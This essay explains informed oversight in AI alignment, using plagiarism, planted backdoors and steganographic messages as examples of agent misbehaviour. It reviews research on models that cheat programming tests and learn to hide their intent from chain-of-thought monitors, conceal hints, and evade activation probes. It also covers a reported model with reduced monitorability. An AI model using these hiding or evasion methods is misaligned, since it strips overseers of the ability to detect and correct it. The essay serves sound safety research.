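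A hidden message also needs a purpose. Anwar and colleagues observe that senders generally use steganography to achieve something else. Hiding a message to C in a cat picture does not raise the picture's score. But a language model might encode its reasoning because training penalises a kind of reasoning that helps it with the task, and in that case the encoding raises its score.

Plagiarism is more likely than steganography to arise by accident. An agent that has learned from many books will sometimes reproduce part of one, and training can reinforce the copying. The agent is much less likely to discover public-key encryption by chance, because C can read nothing until A gets every step right. A hidden message like the one in MIRI's example therefore probably requires an agent that plans ahead and has a goal beyond its current score.

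The harm also arrives at different times. A user who wanted original work loses something as soon as a copy arrives, even if nobody ever finds the source. The earlier author suffers if the copy takes readers or credit. A backdoor may do no damage for years, or ever, and the user can still repair the program in the meantime. Flaws can stay undetected for a long time. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) mentions two accidental ones in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, the Heartbleed bug and Debian's faulty random number generator, which both escaped notice for more than two years. A hidden message can do its damage as soon as C reads it. The user cannot take it back and may never connect the damage with the picture.

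### Coincidences, accidents and authorised marks

Suppose two authors who have never read each other's work write the same passage. If the user wants novelty, the later passage fails, even though its author did not copy. If the user objects to copying, the later author has done nothing wrong. B can sometimes use the length and strangeness of a matching passage to infer whether it was copied. Say B initially puts the probability of copying at 1 per cent, and a copyist would certainly produce a match. If an independent writer would produce the same sentence one time in 1,000, the match raises the probability of copying to about 91 per cent. If half of all writers would use the same phrase, the probability rises only to about 2 per cent.

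The choice between the two complaints also affects training. A rule based on resemblance would punish an agent for matching a book it had no way to find, so the agent Saunders describes might avoid writing about Shakespeare.

An accidental bug may be identical, line for line, to a planted one, and B should reject both programs. But the expected harm depends partly on how the bug got there, because somebody is more likely to be waiting to exploit a planted one. If the chance of an attack before the next repair is 5 per cent for the accidental bug and 60 per cent for the planted one, the planted bug puts the user at much greater risk.

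The history of a flaw matters even more when B has to decide what to do with A. If A made an honest mistake, it will probably make similar ones that ordinary testing may find, but if A planted the flaw, it may next choose one that B is unlikely to catch. In amplification, copies of A will help to oversee the next agent, so why A produced the flaw may matter more than the flawed program.

Random bits can also decode to a message by chance, but this hardly matters for long messages. Suppose that, of the 2^800 possible strings of 100 bytes, 2^150 read as sensible English. The chance that a random string decrypts to one of them is 1 in 2^650. The reversed example on jessicat's page is similar. If the forbidden strings come from inputs with 128 free bits and the function returns 256 bits, a random string has at most a 1 in 2^128 chance of being forbidden. In practice, a rule about the string and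 a rule about how A made it will give the same result.

A short message, however, can appear in an innocent picture by chance. Suppose C reads only the last bit of each picture and takes a 1 to mean "go". Half of all innocent pictures then decode to "go", but C learns nothing from them because the bit has no connection with anything A knows. To send C information, A has to set the bit according to the facts, so that a different situation would have produced a different bit. This is a property of how A chooses its outputs, and a single picture cannot have it. U(x, y) must give two identical pictures the same value, even if the last bit came from a coin toss in one and was a tip-off in the other. C could also act on the coin toss and cause harm without having received any information.

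An authorised watermark shows that hidden information is not always a flaw. According to *How dangerous is encoded reasoning*, watermarking puts a hidden signature on every sample to identify its origin, while a steganographic message need not relate to the output that carries it. Suppose the user asks A to mark its pictures so that the user's software can recognise them as machine-made. The pictures now contain information that only a key-holder can read, as they would if A were hiding a message to C in them, but here the user asked for it, and U(x, y) can express this if the request is part of the task.

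A can also hide a message of its own in the watermark if the task lets A choose among several valid marks, just as it could by choosing among acceptable pictures. If the task instead fixes every bit of the mark and B has the key, B can check the mark exactly.

Permission has a similar effect on copying, since a user who asks for quotations does not object to finding them. Permission matters less for a backdoor. If the user asks for a hidden maintenance login, A has not deceived anyone, but a thief who learns the password can still get in. This is another reason to treat a backdoor as a defect of the program, regardless of why it was added.

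### A backdoor that sends a message

A single program can combine a backdoor with hidden messages. Suppose A writes an encryption program for the user. Secure encryption uses fresh random numbers each time, so the same text has many valid encrypted forms. A backdoored program can generate several of these and release one that also encodes part of the user's secret key. Anyone with a separate key that A built into the program can collect the encrypted texts and recover the user's key from them.

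Cryptographers call this an algorithm substitution attack. Berndt and Liśkiewicz studied it for symmetric encryption, in which the sender and receiver share a key. They proved that an attack that is reliable and undetectable from the program's outputs exists if and only if a reliable and secure steganographic system exists for the channel formed by the encrypted texts. They note that Simmons's prisoners' problem grew out of concern about such attacks during work on the SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

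The program leaks the key slowly. At three bits per encrypted text, it needs 43 texts to send a 128-bit key, and it has to try about eight versions of each text on average. Each additional bit per text doubles the number of versions. Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that if an attack does not rely on the details of the encryption program, the number of bits it can hide in each text grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the key length. They also prove that an attack can be detected if it alters only the deterministic parts of a system, where each input has a single correct output.

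Unlike backdoors as they are usually described, this one has no rare trigger and works in every run. The user's texts always decrypt correctly, so the program will always pass a test of whether it encrypts properly. Like a hidden message, the backdoor does harm only if somebody collects the outputs and has the right key.

B's options depend on what it is scoring. If A submits the program, B can read the code and look for the part that chooses between versions, although Berndt and Liśkiewicz warn that only very specialised experts can judge cryptographic code. If A encrypts the text itself and submits only the result, B has no code to read. Berndt and Liśkiewicz call an attack undetectable if no feasible test of the outputs can detect it, even when the tester chooses the texts and the user's keys.

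### Easier to execute than to detect

All three examples fit the remark by Taylor and colleagues that some bad actions are "easier to execute than they are to detect". However, detection can be difficult in several ways, and B's advantage helps much more with some than with others.

Searching a library takes a lot of computation, but B can reduce it by building an index once and using it for every submission, or by learning which books A is likely to copy. A can respond by making the library larger, but only by writing more books. Encryption gives A a much better response. Adding ten bits to the key takes A almost no extra computation and cancels out a thousandfold increase in the speed of an overseer that tries every key. Some encryption schemes can be attacked by better methods than trying every key, but designers choose key lengths with those methods in mind.

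Saunders proposes raising the penalty as the chance of detection falls, which works only if B has some chance of detecting a forbidden action. In the library example, B catches a copy one time in 10,000, so a penalty of about 9,000 is enough to make A's expected reward for copying negative. If B could read a thousand times faster, a penalty of about 8 would be enough.

Now suppose B tries to read a hidden message by guessing C's private key, which is one of 2^128 equally likely possibilities. With a billion guesses, B's chance of success is about 3 in 10^30. If the picture scores 0.9, the penalty has to be about 3 × 10^29. Both examples meet the condition that detection be possible, but nobody could train an agent with a penalty that large and that rare.

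Christiano's oracle model hides this difference because it represents plagiarism as a search through 2^80 strings, which is more like guessing a key than searching a library. A real library is organized, which helps B draw up a shortlist, so the model understates what a smarter overseer can do about ordinary copying.

Backdoors and hidden messages can present either kind of difficulty. A careful reader may find a badly disguised flaw in a short program, but the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed are undetectable under cryptographic assumptions. Similarly, Anwar and colleagues found that more time helped monitoring models work out simple code words, but extra time examining the text would not help against perfectly secure steganography.

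The other difficulty is that an overseer cannot tell from the output whether A copied a passage or deliberately chose the last bit of a picture. This is true even for an overseer with unlimited computing power, which could compare the passage with every book ever written and find the one it matches, or decrypt the bit and read "go".

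## What the overseer gains from seeing how the output was made

An overseer, B, that cannot judge an agent's work from the output alone needs more information. B could record what the agent, A, consulted, examine A's computation, or make A report on its own work. Saunders has also proposed ways to give more weight to honest disclosures and rare detections. How much these remedies help depends on whether the problem is a copied book, a flawed program or a hidden message.

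### Records of what the agent consulted

Christiano later distinguished two ways A might have obtained the picture it copied. If A looked it up in an external memory while drawing, B can check which pictures A looked at. The same may be possible if A used attention, a mechanism that sets how much a neural network draws on each part of its input. But if training stored features of the picture in A's weights, A can copy it without looking anything up. Christiano thought B would need new techniques to access that information.

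In the library example, a record of the books A opened leaves B far fewer to check. Suppose A opened 40 of the 10 million books while writing. B has time for 1,000 comparisons, so it can check all 40, and A gains nothing by choosing an obscure source. The software that fetches the books should keep the record, because A could leave a title out of its own list. B must still compare the texts, since A may open a book without copying from it.

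For a memorised source, the corresponding record is the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool that searches this record for language models whose training data are public. The tool searches trillions of words and word fragments and, within seconds, finds the parts of a model's answer that appear there verbatim. A match doesn't prove that the model took the words from that document. The tool also doesn't find paraphrases, so if A has reworded something it memorised, B must still search a very large library for the source.

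Records of sources help less with a backdoor, because A can invent a flaw without consulting anything. A log of A's tests may be more useful. If A ran the program on an input that made it fail, then submitted it unrepaired, the log shows that A knew about the flaw. The log can therefore expose an agent that leaves in a flaw because fixing it would lower its score, but not one that noticed the flaw just by reading the code.

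In the cat-picture example, A has to encrypt its message. If A runs ordinary encryption software, B can see this in the log, and A has no obvious reason to encrypt anything to draw a cat. B can then reject the picture without detecting the message in it. If A encrypts the message inside its own network, the log contains nothing unusual.

### Reading the computation

Jessicat considers letting B see A's thought processes as well as its output. B would then have all the information A has, which the argument for adequate oversight requires. However, jessicat points out that B would have to understand something about A's mental architecture, and that a more general solution would make only weak assumptions about that architecture.

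B needs to understand only what A knows about its output, not everything about A. Linear regression, for example, fits a straight line to data better than a person could by hand, but it probably involves no knowledge that a person with the same data lacks. A large neural network is harder to read because training adjusts its weights to earn more reward, and nothing in that process keeps its reasoning readable.

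If B can read A's computation, it gains most in the steganography example, where greater intelligence helped it least. A has to represent its message in some form before encrypting it, so B can see the message without breaking the encryption. B can also see which memorised book A drew on when it plagiarised, or that A knows of an input that triggers a backdoor in its program.

Obfuscated programs limit what B can learn from seeing how A produced its output. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues used such programs to prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence against backdoors always works. An agent is also a program, so no method of reading A is guaranteed to work on every agent that training might produce. Training seems unlikely to produce a fully obfuscated agent by accident, because obfuscation makes programs much larger and slower. But if B lowers the score whenever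 it sees a flaw in A's reasoning, training may favour reasoning that B can't read.

Cryptography also shows that a general solution would have to get information from A, not just study its outputs more carefully. In jessicat's reversed example, B cannot feasibly tell from a string whether A made it with the one-way function, so a method that scores such outputs correctly must make A leak this cryptographic information.

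This requirement causes a problem when A has a good reason to keep a secret. Suppose the user asks A for a private key. To check that A didn't choose a key it has already shared with an outsider, B may have to see how A chose it. B then knows the key too, so the user has to trust both of them. Sometimes A can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But A will only supply a proof of something it wants B to believe.

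One response to the danger of unreadable agents is to inspect A throughout training. If training changes A gradually, B can compare each version with an earlier one that it understood. If a problem persists once it appears, B can find the first bad one among 1,024 saved versions in ten inspections by halving the range each time. But future training methods may not change A gradually. Training could also reward a line of thought that happens to trigger a mistake in B's evaluation. A would not have planned to deceive anyone, so B would find no such plan in A's reasoning.

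Taylor and colleagues reviewed the transparency techniques available in 2016 and concluded that this work had not yet addressed highly capable systems that might manipulate their supervisors. In its current programme, the Alignment Research Center hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains, flag deception, and train against those flags. An optional part of the plan would check whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". The theoretical limits are also unsettled. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute asks when backdoors are discoverable and whether models can hide information in their outputs.

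### Paying the agent for a report

Instead of reading A's computation, B could ask A to describe it. Christiano suggested that A produce a report alongside its output, to help B evaluate it. In the example from Taylor and colleagues, the output is a story and the report lists the works that the story refers to or copies from. If A's only reward is B's final score, A has no reason to list a work it copied. Christiano therefore considered adding a reward for informativeness:

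reward = B + λ · Info.

Here B is the overseer's score, Info measures how much the report helps the overseer to judge the output, and λ sets how much informativeness counts. Suppose that A can do honest work, copy and admit it, or copy and conceal it, with these made-up values:

| | B | Info | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 1 | Reward if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
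| Disclosed copy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Concealed copy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Honest work beats a concealed copy only if 0.6 + 0.1λ is more than 0.9, so λ must be above 3. It beats a disclosed copy only if 0.6 + 0.1λ is more than 0.2 + 0.9λ, so λ must be below 0.5. No value of λ meets both conditions, so honest work is never A's best choice. A does best by concealing a copy when λ is below about 0.78, and by disclosing it when λ is above that.

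A chooses both the output and the report, so rewarding information encourages A to produce outputs with a lot to reveal, as a comment on jessicat's page points out. Honest work has little to reveal, so its Info value is only 0.1. If that value were 0.8, then λ = 1 would give honest work a reward of 1.4, more than either kind of copy. A higher Info value may be possible for code, where A can submit a formal proof, but not for novels or cat pictures, where an honest agent has no short proof to offer.

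Christiano also considered training A's work and its report on separate objectives. A would choose the work that B would score highest after reading the report, and would write the report only to be informative about that work. With the figures above, if A copied, it would admit this in the report, because admitting it earns 0.9 for informativeness and concealing it earns nothing. Copying would then score 0.2, so A would do honest work, which scores 0.6.

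Christiano thought this fell short of solving the problem, because both outputs come from the same agent, and what A does while choosing its work affects what it can later report. A copy still scores 0.9 if the report fails to reveal it, so training rewards any way of working that leaves A with less to report. The designer could give the two jobs to separate systems, but then the system that writes the report wouldn't automatically have the other's information. It would have to interpret the other system's computation, which is the task B wanted help with.

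*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more recent version of the problem, in which a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine. The model may "know" that a plan involves tampering even though its predicted pictures don't show it. The paper's goal is to train a reporter, a system that answers questions about what the model knows. The main worry is that the reporter might learn to give whatever answer a person watching the cameras would believe. That answer is scored as correct in every training case where the person's belief is correct, so those cases can't train the reporter to answer truthfully when the person is wrong. A smarter overseer can check more cases but still can't check facts that only the model has worked out.

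### What a report should contain

Taylor and colleagues ask what form a report would have to take if A could commit plagiarism, steganography and "some third offence that we did not consider". A list of books exposes plagiarism but not a hidden message. B could add fields for hidden messages, the random numbers used to encrypt them, and the inputs that trigger a backdoor, but none of these would help with an offence nobody had thought of.

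A free-text report can describe any offence, but B must then judge whether arbitrary text is informative. If Info measures how far the report changes B's opinion, A may be rewarded as much for a persuasive falsehood as for a useful fact. A can also hide a message in the report itself, and a longer report gives it more room to do so. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose research on which space of reports would be sufficient and on how to train a system to choose good actions and informative reports together.

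Even a willing agent may leave something out. For example, A may have learned from complicated patterns in its training data that a certain kind of output tends to fail, but be unable to give a reason that B can check. B could have another agent argue against A's work, as in debate, a method in which two AI systems try to persuade a judge. This gives the second agent a reason to reveal flaws, but it still has to find them.

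Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a small experiment with a more concrete kind of report. A alters data to remove a sensitive fact while changing the data as little as possible. B receives the altered data, along with the correct value of the fact for half the items, and tries to predict the value for the rest. A gets a higher reward when B fails. But A also has an incentive to keep the fact recoverable by its own network, so training may lead A to encode the fact in a way that only this network can decode.

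A's decoding network can then serve as its report, since B can run it and see how much information the data still contain. A can choose how honest to be by adding random noise to the copy it gives B. This would make the amount of deception measurable, a clear advantage over a written confession. The measurement is possible because the designer knows which fact A is supposed to remove. A commenter on the proposal's forum page welcomed the experiment as a feasible form of steganography for neural networks, but thought that B would need further advances in transparency to learn much from a copy of the decoder.

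### Rewarding each disclosure only once

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, a proposal posted as William_S in May 2017, Saunders tried to remove the conflict between good work and informative reports. B scores each output before reading its report, but uses what it has learned from all previous reports. A earns the extra reward only for information that B could not already have worked out.

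With λ = 1 and the values in the table, the first time A copies a book and explains how, B has no reason to suspect the work and gives it 0.9. The explanation earns another 0.9, for a total of 1.8. If A uses the same trick again, B recognises it and gives the work 0.2, and the explanation earns nothing because it is no longer new. Honest work, which earns 0.6, is then the better choice. A has no reason to hold back the first explanation, because training treats each task separately and A does not care about its scores on later ones.

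How much B gains from an explanation depends on how far B can generalise from it. If A reports only which book it copied, B learns about one book in 10 million. A can copy and report a different book each time, so earlier reports don't tell B which book A will copy next. A report that explains how A rewords its sources may help B much more, because B could use it to build a search tool that detects copying despite the rewording.

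An explanation of a backdoor could likewise teach B to look for a whole class of flaws, whereas knowing a single trigger may not help with the next program. Even a full explanation of a hidden message won't teach B to detect the next one, because the encryption is as strong as before. But once B knows that A hides messages in the lowest-order bits of its pictures, it can overwrite those bits with random numbers, even though it is no better at judging pictures.

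Saunders acknowledges several weaknesses in the proposal. A earns the high reward only once for each type of explanation, so it has few chances to learn to explain well. A may be able to use a deceptive strategy before it can explain it, and until it can, B has no way to tell that anything is wrong. The proposal also doesn't help with deception that has no generalisable explanation. If every strategy can eventually be explained, A becomes aligned "in the limit", which may be too late if one of the early deceptions does serious harm.

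### Penalties for rare detections

Saunders also proposes a penalty that rises as the chance of detection falls. B picks a piece of advice at random, such as a set of books to compare with A's work, and imposes the penalty if the advice exposes anything forbidden. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments must become more severe as they become less certain.

In the library example, B catches a copy one time in 10,000. If the penalty is P, A can expect copying to earn

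0.9999 × 0.9 − 0.0001 × P.

A's expected payoff from copying falls below the 0.6 for honest work when P is about 3,000, and below zero when P is about 9,000. Saunders aims for the higher figure because doing nothing is then better for A than copying. B doesn't need to know the exact chance of detection. If B's estimate is too low, the penalty will be larger than necessary but will still deter any copying that A knows about.

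Saunders suggests extending the method beyond plagiarism by having the advice point to random places in the record of A's memory. Suppose that a plan to plant a backdoor, or a message that A intends to hide, is visible in 10 places out of a million. Checking one place at random gives B a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, so a penalty of about 90,000 would be enough. The penalty makes up for B checking only a sample of the record, but B must still be able to understand what it finds there.

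He also considers drawing the advice from all strings of text below some maximum length, which would cover offences that nobody has listed. Most of these strings are meaningless, and B might wrongly conclude from some of them that a harmless action was forbidden. The chance of drawing a useful string would also be tiny, so the penalty would have to be enormous.

A reply to Saunders discussed the problem that detections may be too rare to occur in training, in which case training would produce the same agent as it would without the penalty. Even at the library's rate of one in 10,000, an agent that copies 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never being caught.

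The reply also gave a formula for the number of examples A needs to estimate an action's average reward to within ε, which is roughly the variance of that reward divided by ε². With a penalty of 9,000, the variance of the reward for copying is about 8,100, so estimating the average to within 0.1 takes about 810,000 attempts at copying. For the backdoor with a 64-bit trigger and a billion tests, A would need about 1.5 trillion attempts. If B had to guess a 128-bit key with a billion tries, A would need about 3 × 10^31.

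Saunders assumes that A can correctly model how B calculates A's rewards. A could then work out the expected penalty for plagiarism without ever receiving it. The designer could also show A invented examples of plagiarism with the correct penalties, but A might learn only that B punishes those particular forms of copying. Invented examples are also a poor way to deter a new kind of steganography, because the designer would have to think of it first.

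The risk of accidental resemblance also weakens the incentive to do honest work. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that its original work will match a book in the library. With a penalty of 3,000, this risk reduces the expected reward for honest work from 0.6 to about 0.45, while deliberate copying still earns about 0.6. B has to raise the penalty to about 6,000 to make honest work as good as copying again, and both options then earn about 0.3. If a match were certain, no penalty would make A prefer honest work.

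The scheme can also give the agent an incentive to copy openly. The penalty is smaller for forms of copying that B detects easily, so an agent that expects B to mistake its original work for a rare kind of plagiarism may prefer to plagiarize in an obvious way. Refusing to work would be even better for the agent, and B can at least see that failure.

One suggested repair combines the penalty with a record of how A produced its output. The advice would consist of a book and a place in A's memory, and B would punish A only if that part of the memory showed A copying the book, so coincidences would go unpunished. But if B had a complete record of the books A consulted, B could read those books itself, and if A had memorised its source, B would again have to understand A's weights. Another repair is to compare A's work with outputs that B already considers acceptable, and to punish A only if its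 work is more suspicious than they are.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This gives B something between a process record and a report. Because the model uses the chain of thought to solve the problem, it can reveal things that the model would leave out of a statement written for B. But the model still writes it, and it may not include everything that affected the answer.

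In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) looked for cheating in programming tasks, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cases they examined, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only its actions. The monitor was a weaker model than the one it was watching, so an overseer that is smarter than its agent might do better. But when they trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it eventually learned to keep cheating without revealing its intentions. The reasoning had been useful partly because the model was under no pressure to hide anything in it.

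In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. This resembles using a source without acknowledging it, and it shows that the models' reasoning was not a reliable record of what they had drawn on. B could at least see the hint in the prompt, whereas a source the model had memorised would be even easier to miss.

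Evidence from early 2026 was more reassuring, because it suggested that models had little control over their written reasoning. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, with instructions such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters in their reasoning, and that the models could not reliably comply. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning will probably also struggle to keep a plan out of it.

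When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its documentation reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, explains that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. Forkast, a news site, reports from the same card that a measure of models' control over their reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. The inability to control their reasoning that OpenAI had found in models in March was therefore not a lasting safeguard.

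OpenAI tested Astra with and without an incentive to evade monitoring. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The results therefore show that monitoring has become less reliable, but they don't show that Astra usually has something to hide.

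OpenAI's system card also reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning. OpenAI takes this to suggest that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Much of the behaviour in the three examples could still be missed, because a model may need little or no written reasoning to reproduce a memorised passage or to leave a bug it has noticed in a program. Designing an elaborate new backdoor would probably take more written reasoning, so it would be more likely to show up there.

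Researchers disagree about what the change in Astra means for later models. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same network layers repeatedly, so more of its computation can happen without appearing as text. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about the design's effect on Astra than about other companies copying and extending it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, a 2025 paper whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers had already called monitoring written reasoning valuable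 but "fragile".

### What internal activations reveal

If the text doesn't contain the information B needs, B can look at the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. A common method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a pattern in these numbers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, then tested them in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

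These figures are impressive, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider the probes a robust defence. A 1 per cent false alarm rate is also high if deception is rare. Suppose one output in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 95 per cent of them. In a million outputs, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. B would have to examine every flagged output by other means, though this is much better than examining all million.

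A probe for deception also wouldn't identify the book that A copied, and it might not respond if A reproduced a memorised passage without recognising it. For a backdoor or a hidden message, a warning that A is concealing something could be enough for B to reject the output, even if B never found the trigger or decrypted the message. Nobody has shown that probes work this well on an agent that has learned to insert such flaws while earning high scores from its overseer.

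Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not readily admit to, and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through its ordinary interface, failed. This supports the case for looking beyond outputs, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because the successful teams also searched the training data.

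Activations can become misleading when they are optimised against a monitor, just as written reasoning can. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) tested monitors that look for harmful behaviour in a model's activations. Their deliberate attacks could often reduce the share of harmful cases detected from 100 per cent to zero while the harmful behaviour continued. An ordinary agent may never face such an attack, but if B uses a probe's output to set A's reward, training itself rewards A for evading the probe. B can partly avoid this problem by keeping some probes out of the reward and using them only to check the finished agent.

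## Whether the examples show a problem that training must solve

Giving the overseer, B, a view of how the agent, A, works takes effort and may limit what A can do, so it matters whether B needs one. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to online discussions of AI alignment, doubted whether B does in comments on "Thoughts on reward engineering", after Christiano republished the post in his *Iterated Amplification* sequence. Christiano answered most of his points, and a few other readers joined the discussion.

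### Original art as a low-stakes example

Dai said he had never really understood the motivation for informed oversight because he didn't see why an AI needed to create original art. Christiano referred him to a newer example, in which an agent that defends a computer learns to hide successful attacks. He added that an agent rewarded for acquiring resources could similarly convince its user that it had acquired them when it had not.

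This partly answers the objection, because the picture example isolates a gap between what A knows and what B knows, and that gap can also exist when the output is a security decision. But the stakes affect how reliable a solution has to be. If one output in 10,000 has a flaw that B misses, then 100,000 outputs will contain about ten such flaws, which would be a nuisance if they were copied pictures but could be a disaster if they were break-ins.

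Another reader suggested that AI with the moral judgement of a thoughtful person might be good enough. Christiano replied that the hard part was factual. An overseer has to work out whether people still understand and control their situation, and powerful optimisation could produce a situation that merely looks fine.

### Refusing what the overseer cannot understand

Dai then asked why B couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. This would limit A to B's level of ability, but amplification would later produce a more capable B.

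Christiano's reply depends on competitiveness, the requirement that a safe system perform about as well as systems others could build with less care. He agreed that human-level reasoning would be fine if nobody else were building AI with more powerful reasoning. Otherwise, a cautious system that falls far behind may have little influence on what happens.

Suppose an action, X, reliably has good results for reasons that are hard to discover. Doctors, for example, have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete account of how they work. An agent that learns from past results can choose X, but if B insists on understanding why X works, B has to reject it. A later, amplified B may understand X, but by then the agent may have found a more sophisticated action, Y, that this B doesn't understand either, so the overseer may never catch up.

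Dai asked why B couldn't approve X simply because it had worked. Christiano answered that if B accepts the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", A may again know something that B doesn't, such as why a result that looks good is actually bad.

Part of the disagreement arose because they had different overseers in mind. Dai assumed, from Christiano's earlier writing on approval-directed agents, that B would reward only actions whose good consequences it could foresee. In the security example, B instead rewards A afterwards if no attack seems to have happened. Christiano acknowledged that the discussion had been switching between proposals. Made-up values show why neither kind of overseer is satisfactory:

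| Action | True value | Score from foresight | Score from apparent results | Score from an informed overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| X, which works for obscure reasons | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Z, whose results only look good | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the overseer B scores the agent A by foresight, A chooses the familiar action and gives up the extra value of X. If B scores by apparent results, A chooses Z. A has a reason to choose X only if B is informed.

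Christiano's reply is convincing against refusal as a general policy if competitors exist and hard-to-explain regularities matter as much as he thinks. It is weaker for tasks where B can demand a simple method without giving up much, as it sometimes can with code. A more basic limitation of refusal is that a rule against confusing outputs wouldn't apply to the original examples. A copied picture doesn't look confusing, and neither does a cat picture with random lowest-order bits, so B has no reason to think it has failed to understand either.

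Dai suspected that A had an advantage because training changes A in response to every past example, while B judges each new action from a fixed state of knowledge. He suggested letting B see the training data. Christiano thought this made informed oversight look less hopeless, but he saw no guarantee that B could learn as much from the data as A had.

A powerful overseer also takes a lot of resources to run, which could make the system uncompetitive for a different reason. Christiano's answer was to use it less often. Suppose A uses one unit of resources to perform a task and B uses ten to score the result. Scoring all 1,000 tasks raises the total from 1,000 to 11,000 units, whereas scoring one task in 100 raises it only to 1,100. But scoring fewer outputs makes rare flaws even rarer in training. If B detects one in 10,000 of the copies it scores, and it scores one output in 100, it will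 detect only one copy in a million.

### An overseer acting without the agent

Dai's third objection was that B might be no worse off with A than without it. B could ask how much it would approve of an action if B had thought of the action itself. B would sometimes approve an action without foreseeing its bad consequences, but it would also make such mistakes when acting alone.

Christiano replied that someone who works out a sophisticated plan understands why it works, unless they found it by luck or through a very powerful search. He considered such a search dangerous for the same reason as A.

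A larger search is much more likely to select a plan that B has misjudged, even if B's judgement is equally reliable. Suppose B misjudges one plan in 1,000, giving it 0.95 when it is worth only 0.1, and never gives a sound plan more than 0.9. If B thinks of ten plans and picks the one it scores highest, the chance that it picks a misjudged one is about 1 per cent. If A searches 10,000 plans for the one B will score highest, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent.

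The reply works well for plagiarism and steganography. An artist who draws a picture from scratch has not copied one, and someone who fills in a picture's least significant bits at random will almost never produce a long message. The reply works less well for code, because programmers often introduce vulnerabilities they don't know about.

Dai also found a tension in Christiano's position. Christiano had said that an overseer sometimes has to trust an action because similar actions turned out well, which means the overseer doesn't fully understand its own decisions. Dai gave the example of protecting a network with an imperfect attack detector. If he tries several defences and one happens to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack, he will conclude that the defence works and keep using it. He will have misled himself with no agent involved. An overseer acting alone is therefore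 safer only to the extent that it searches less than the agent or understands more of what it finds.

### Imitation and goals that arise inside the model

The discriminator that Christiano discussed in May 2016 could not tell an original picture from a copy. Dai raised the possibility of a more direct kind of imitation, supervised learning, in which A learns from examples of what B would do and nobody scores its outputs.

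Christiano agreed that informed oversight would no longer be necessary for outer alignment, which means choosing the objective to train A towards. It would still be necessary for inner alignment, which means making sure that the trained model pursues that objective. Training might produce an inner optimiser, a model that runs its own search for ways to reach some other goal. Such a model might do well in training and behave very differently later.

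Saunders suggested using scores instead because, with limited computing power, a system may find it much easier to find an action B approves of than to imitate B. Christiano added that the aim was to be competitive. Dai didn't find this convincing. People normally use reinforcement learning when they have no demonstrator, when scores are easier to get than demonstrations, or when they want to do better than the demonstrator. In amplification, B can already demonstrate the performance that A should reach. Christiano accepted that if reinforcement learning added nothing, there would be no need to worry about its rewards. His case against imitation therefore depends on an empirical claim about performance, which the three examples do not address.

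A can also copy B's mistakes when it learns by imitation. Saunders pointed out that if the examples come from a large search, the search may find an action that looks good but is bad. A would then learn to reproduce it with much less computation, which would require learning something about what such actions have in common. If B knew this too, it might recognise the action as bad.

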